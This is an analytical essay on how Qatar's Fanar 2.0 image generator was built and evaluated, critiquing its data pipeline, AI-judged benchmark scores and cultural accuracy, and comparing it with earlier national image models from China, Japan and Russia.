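The team first drew up a tree of topics, from general to specific, including landmarks, regional architecture, religious settings and daily life in Arab and Islamic countries. It then used AI to help turn the tree into more than 23,000 search terms. Some terms came from users' prompts and others from subjects that existing collections seemed to lack. Each Google search supplied at most 100 pictures, which keeps a famous building like the Burj Khalifa from filling the collection. But a search for a small Yemeni town may return far fewer than 100 correct pictures.

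The searches produced over two million pictures. Software then removed those that were blurred, too small, off-topic, indecent or watermarked. The team reports that about 37%, or roughly 480,000, remained, although 37% of two million is 740,000. Duplicates may explain part of the gap, since they made up 25% of the pictures from the team's older collections.

An AI model described each picture and filled in labels such as the city, the country and the visible buildings. It could also use the search term and the web address. A language model then wrote about ten captions of different lengths for each picture. The search term helps identify buildings that a model may not recognise from the picture alone, such as a pale modern museum. It can also spread mistakes. If a search for a mosque in Fez returns one in Meknes, the caption may name the wrong city. The team looks for mislabelled pictures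 by checking for cities paired with the wrong country, which wouldn't catch this error because both cities are in Morocco.

The labels also help find gaps. When the team listed the most common buildings in its pictures of Istanbul, the famous Eyüp Sultan Mosque was missing, so the team knew what to search for next. This check is sensible and takes little work, but someone has to know which buildings belong on the list, and it can't find missing types of ordinary houses, which have no names.

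The way the team prepared the training pictures may have made the model worse at depicting buildings. Every picture had to be a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the team enlarged small pictures with software that adds detail and used FLUX to extend the shorter side. An ordinary photograph, 1.5 times as wide as it is high, fills only two-thirds of a square, and FLUX has to invent the rest. If the photograph shows a street in Fez, the model may learn partly from walls and roofs that FLUX made up, even though the project began because FLUX depicted such streets poorly. Cropping would lose part of the building but add nothing false. The team compared several ways of preparing the pictures but reports no results for buildings.

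### Training and rewriting

The team built the first version, described in *Fanar* (2025), by fine-tuning Stable Cascade, which works on very small compressed pictures and is quick to train. For the new version, the team considered Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen's image model but chose FLUX.1-schnell for its balance of quality and speed.

Training took 200,000 steps with four pictures per step, or 800,000 in total, so each picture appeared 1.7 times on average, compared with 16 to 22 times in SCoFT. The lower repetition makes the model less likely to copy single photographs, but a landmark with five photographs would appear only about eight times during training. The team tried more than 60 configurations before choosing this one.

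When a user writes in Arabic, Fanar translates the prompt into English, because the team had many more English captions than Arabic ones. A second step rewrites the prompt to make it more specific and enforce cultural constraints. As in other systems, this rewriting could add clichés, such as palm trees and arches on a street in Beirut. The team says it tested ways of adjusting prompts but gives no figures for their effect.

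### The scores

For the test, the team wrote 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic settings. One asks for a wide-angle photograph of the Museum of Islamic Art at dusk, reflected in the water of the bay. Others describe food, family life, clothing and religious occasions. Each model made one picture per prompt, and Gemini scored it from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria, which the team combined into five groups:

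| | Overall | Follows the prompt | Image quality | Accuracy | Culture | Text in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 31.1 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 78.3 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 80.7 | 78.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen | 84.1 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 87.8 | 78.6 | 49.9 |
| ChatGPT | 92.6 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
| Fanar 2.0 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 93.5 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 43.6 |

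The most informative comparison is with FLUX.1-schnell, the model the team started from. Fine-tuning raised every score, including culture by 6.6 points, accuracy by 5.0 and image quality by 3.0, so there is no sign of a general loss of quality. But every prompt was about an Arab or Islamic setting, and a loss would be more likely to appear in pictures of Tokyo or Nairobi.

Fanar's first place for culture is much less certain, since it leads ChatGPT by only 0.34 points. The team estimated a margin of error below 0.1 by having Gemini judge the same pictures repeatedly. This measures how consistent Gemini is, but each model made only one picture per prompt, and another picture might have scored differently. If the scores of individual pictures typically varied by 15 points, chance could easily shift the difference between two models by 0.7. ChatGPT was more than nine points ahead on accuracy.

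The test also favours Fanar in a way that the margin of error doesn't account for. The team used the test's scores to help choose Fanar's training data and settings, while the competing models were not tuned using it. The team mentions no separate set of prompts for the final comparison, and among 60 configurations, some will suit these 1,000 prompts partly by luck.

Using Gemini as the judge may cause a further problem. The team doesn't name the AI model that labelled the generator's training pictures, but it used Gemini 2.5 Flash for similar labels when training Fanar to understand images. If Gemini both labelled the pictures and graded the results, it could mistake one mosque for another at both stages and grade a picture of the wrong mosque as correct.

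### Doha, Cairo or Fez?

Fanar's culture score combines three criteria: correct clothing and modesty, accurate Islamic context, and Arabic cultural alignment. If they count equally, a 20-point rise in clothing alone would raise the score by 6.7 points, slightly more than Fanar's whole gain over FLUX. Modesty is a reasonable goal for a public service in Qatar, but an image can meet it and still show the wrong museum behind the people.

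"Scene accuracy" is more relevant to places, but the team combines it with the accuracy of people and the consistency of the picture. Only one of the 12 criteria, following the prompt, has its own published score, and there is no separate score for the prompts about landmarks and architecture. The published figures therefore can't show whether Fanar draws buildings better than FLUX.

The test doesn't specifically reward telling one Arab city from another. Gemini judges each picture against the prompt without a reference photograph, so it has to rely on what it has learned about how, for example, the old city of Fez looks. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026), which introduces a test with pictures from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, reports that models like Gemini confuse the cultural objects of neighbouring countries. Hanini (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*,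 warns that they may connect an Arab country with Islamic art even when the picture gives no reason to. A model that makes these mistakes could give full marks to a picture of Doha with a Cairo minaret, just as automatic labels can reward symbols.

Other studies have compared AI judges with people, and agreement varies greatly with the question. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 46% on whether a drum's head was made of the right material. Many of the criteria it judged badly were ones that community members considered very important. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that AI judges matched people fairly well on overall ratings but differed from them on individual qualities, which casts some doubt on Fanar's 12 separate criteria.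 Giving the judge real photographs for comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. When Rege and colleagues did this with an older Gemini model, its similarity scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with people's.

A small study from Kuwait shows the kind of error that Fanar's test could miss. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Architectural Design, Identity, and Culture-Making*, Al-Haroun (2024) had 13 architecture students use Midjourney to recreate 30 buildings in Kuwait City, Riyadh and Doha. The students wrote detailed prompts that included the building's name, refined the closest picture for up to five rounds, and compared the result with a photograph.

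The images of Qatar's 2022 World Cup stadiums were almost exactly right. Those of mosques were much less accurate, and only one of four was close to the original. A modern mosque in Riyadh was shown with a minaret in the style of the Fatimids, the dynasty that founded Cairo. Kuwait's Grand Mosque was shown with four minarets instead of one, and the Seif Palace in Kuwait looked Indian. For the Museum of Islamic Art, Midjourney arranged the building's blocks roughly correctly but changed the colours and added arches.

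The prompts may have caused some of these errors, since they all included the words "culture", "identity" and "tradition", and many asked for "Islamic patterns" or carved lattice windows. The students also judged the results themselves. Still, the errors are specific enough for anyone to check against a photograph, and most of the wrong buildings would look Arab or Islamic to an outsider.

Fanar may even strengthen this flattening. The team presents it as an improvement that men in Arab settings more reliably wear a *thobe* and *ghutra*, the long robe and headcloth of the Gulf. One of its sample prompts, "Man drinking tea from a small glass", doesn't mention a country. Like K-StyleLoRA's Korean default, a Gulf default suits local users but not someone in Morocco. The team doesn't report whether buildings change in the same way, but if they do, a prompt for just a "house" might produce a Gulf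 villa.

It would be easy to test. The same prompt, such as "a residential street in", could end in Doha, Cairo, Fez, Sanaa or Beirut, with the same random starting points for each city. Residents of all five would then try to match the pictures to the cities, along with real photographs to measure how well they recognize each place. The prompts would not ask for people, so that nobody could guess the city from the clothes. If residents often mistook Fez for Doha before fine-tuning and did so less often afterwards, Fanar would have learned something about places that its present scores don't measure.

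### Earlier national models

Earlier national projects used very different amounts of data:

| | Picture-caption pairs | Captions | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-ViLG 2.0 (China) | 170 million | Chinese, partly translated from English | 320 A100 processors for 18 days |
| Japanese Stable Diffusion | About 100 million | Japanese | Not given |
| CRAFT (Russia) | About 200,000 | Written by people in Russian, translated into English | 500,000 steps on 416 A100 processors |
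| Fanar 2.0 (Qatar) | About 480,000 | Written by AI | 200,000 steps with four pictures each |

The Chinese internet company Baidu built the largest of these models. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0* on Baidu's own Chinese data and English collections such as LAION. The model has about 24 billion parameters, counting all ten of the networks it uses for different stages of removing noise. A single processor would have needed almost 16 years to train it. In a test of 300 Chinese and English prompts, people preferred its pictures to those of DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, but the prompts tested general ability rather than how well it depicted Chinese places.

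The Japanese company rinna started from Stable Diffusion instead, because it had only a twentieth as much data as the original. rinna's *Japanese Stable Diffusion* describes training in two stages. In the first, the company replaced the English text encoder with a Japanese one and left the image network unchanged. Given the Japanese word for "salary man", an office worker, the model then drew a businessman with a Western face. He looked Japanese only after the second stage, when rinna trained both parts together. By the same logic, an Arabic text encoder wouldn't by itself change how the model draws a house. This supports the Fanar team's decision to keep English prompts and focus on the image network.

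*CRAFT* (Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Sber AI, part of the Russian bank Sber, lists about 8,000 people, objects and other subjects connected with Russian culture. Training on unfiltered search results went badly, so people selected the pictures by hand. AI captions contained many factual errors, and correcting one took longer on average (5.2 minutes) than writing a new one (4.5 minutes). The team therefore had people write all 200,000 captions, which is about 15,000 hours of work at that rate, and a second group checked them.

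Twelve people compared the resulting model, Kandinsky 3.1, with other models on 120 prompts. They preferred it to Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and rated it about equal to DALL·E 3. The comparison included the older Kandinsky 2.2 but not Kandinsky 3.1 before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much the Russian pictures contributed.

CRAFT also reveals two problems that apply to Fanar. The first is mistranslation. Translation turned "cosmonaut" into "astronaut", and the model drew cosmonauts with American flags. Fanar also translates its users' prompts, so a mistranslated building term could bring in foreign architecture. The second problem is that distinct cultures within a region can be treated as one. The Russian team's instructions accepted pictures with elements from other post-Soviet cultures, so a model could learn Georgian or Uzbek buildings as part of the "Russian cultural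 code".

The team has since enlarged the collection. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) reports 768,555 hand-picked images with human-written captions. It also reports special handling of proper names in translation, which should help with places. *RusCode* (2025), a follow-up test, has 125 subcategories, including architecture.

### What a region needs to copy this

Fanar's approach required fewer resources than ERNIE-ViLG 2.0's. It needed no new base model and no human captions, and the project credits six people with the image generator. Those six had access to an institute's 256 advanced H100 processors, which all of Fanar's systems shared. They also had to label the raw pictures with an AI model before they could filter them. The dozens of trials before the final training run took far more resources than the run itself.

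Qatar is also small and has many recent, well-photographed buildings, and the World Cup brought its stadiums worldwide coverage. Money can't quickly buy that advantage elsewhere. Fanar's search terms can find pictures of Qatar, but pictures of a town in Mauritania or rural Yemen may not be online at all. In that case, residents would first have to take them, and a few hundred may be a realistic start.

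A poorer country could still reuse much of the method, because the topic tree, the check for missing landmarks and LoRA all work with small collections. Countries that share a language could also share the computing costs, with Qatar training the model and Yemeni or Sudanese institutions supplying and labelling their own pictures. The danger is that the country that pays also decides what counts as typical. Fanar plans to use its users' prompts and feedback to choose what to collect next, which will favour the places where most of its users live. The team doesn't report how many of the 480,000 pictures come from each country. Publishing those numbers would be a simple first step that would let a Sudanese institution see which of its cities are missing.
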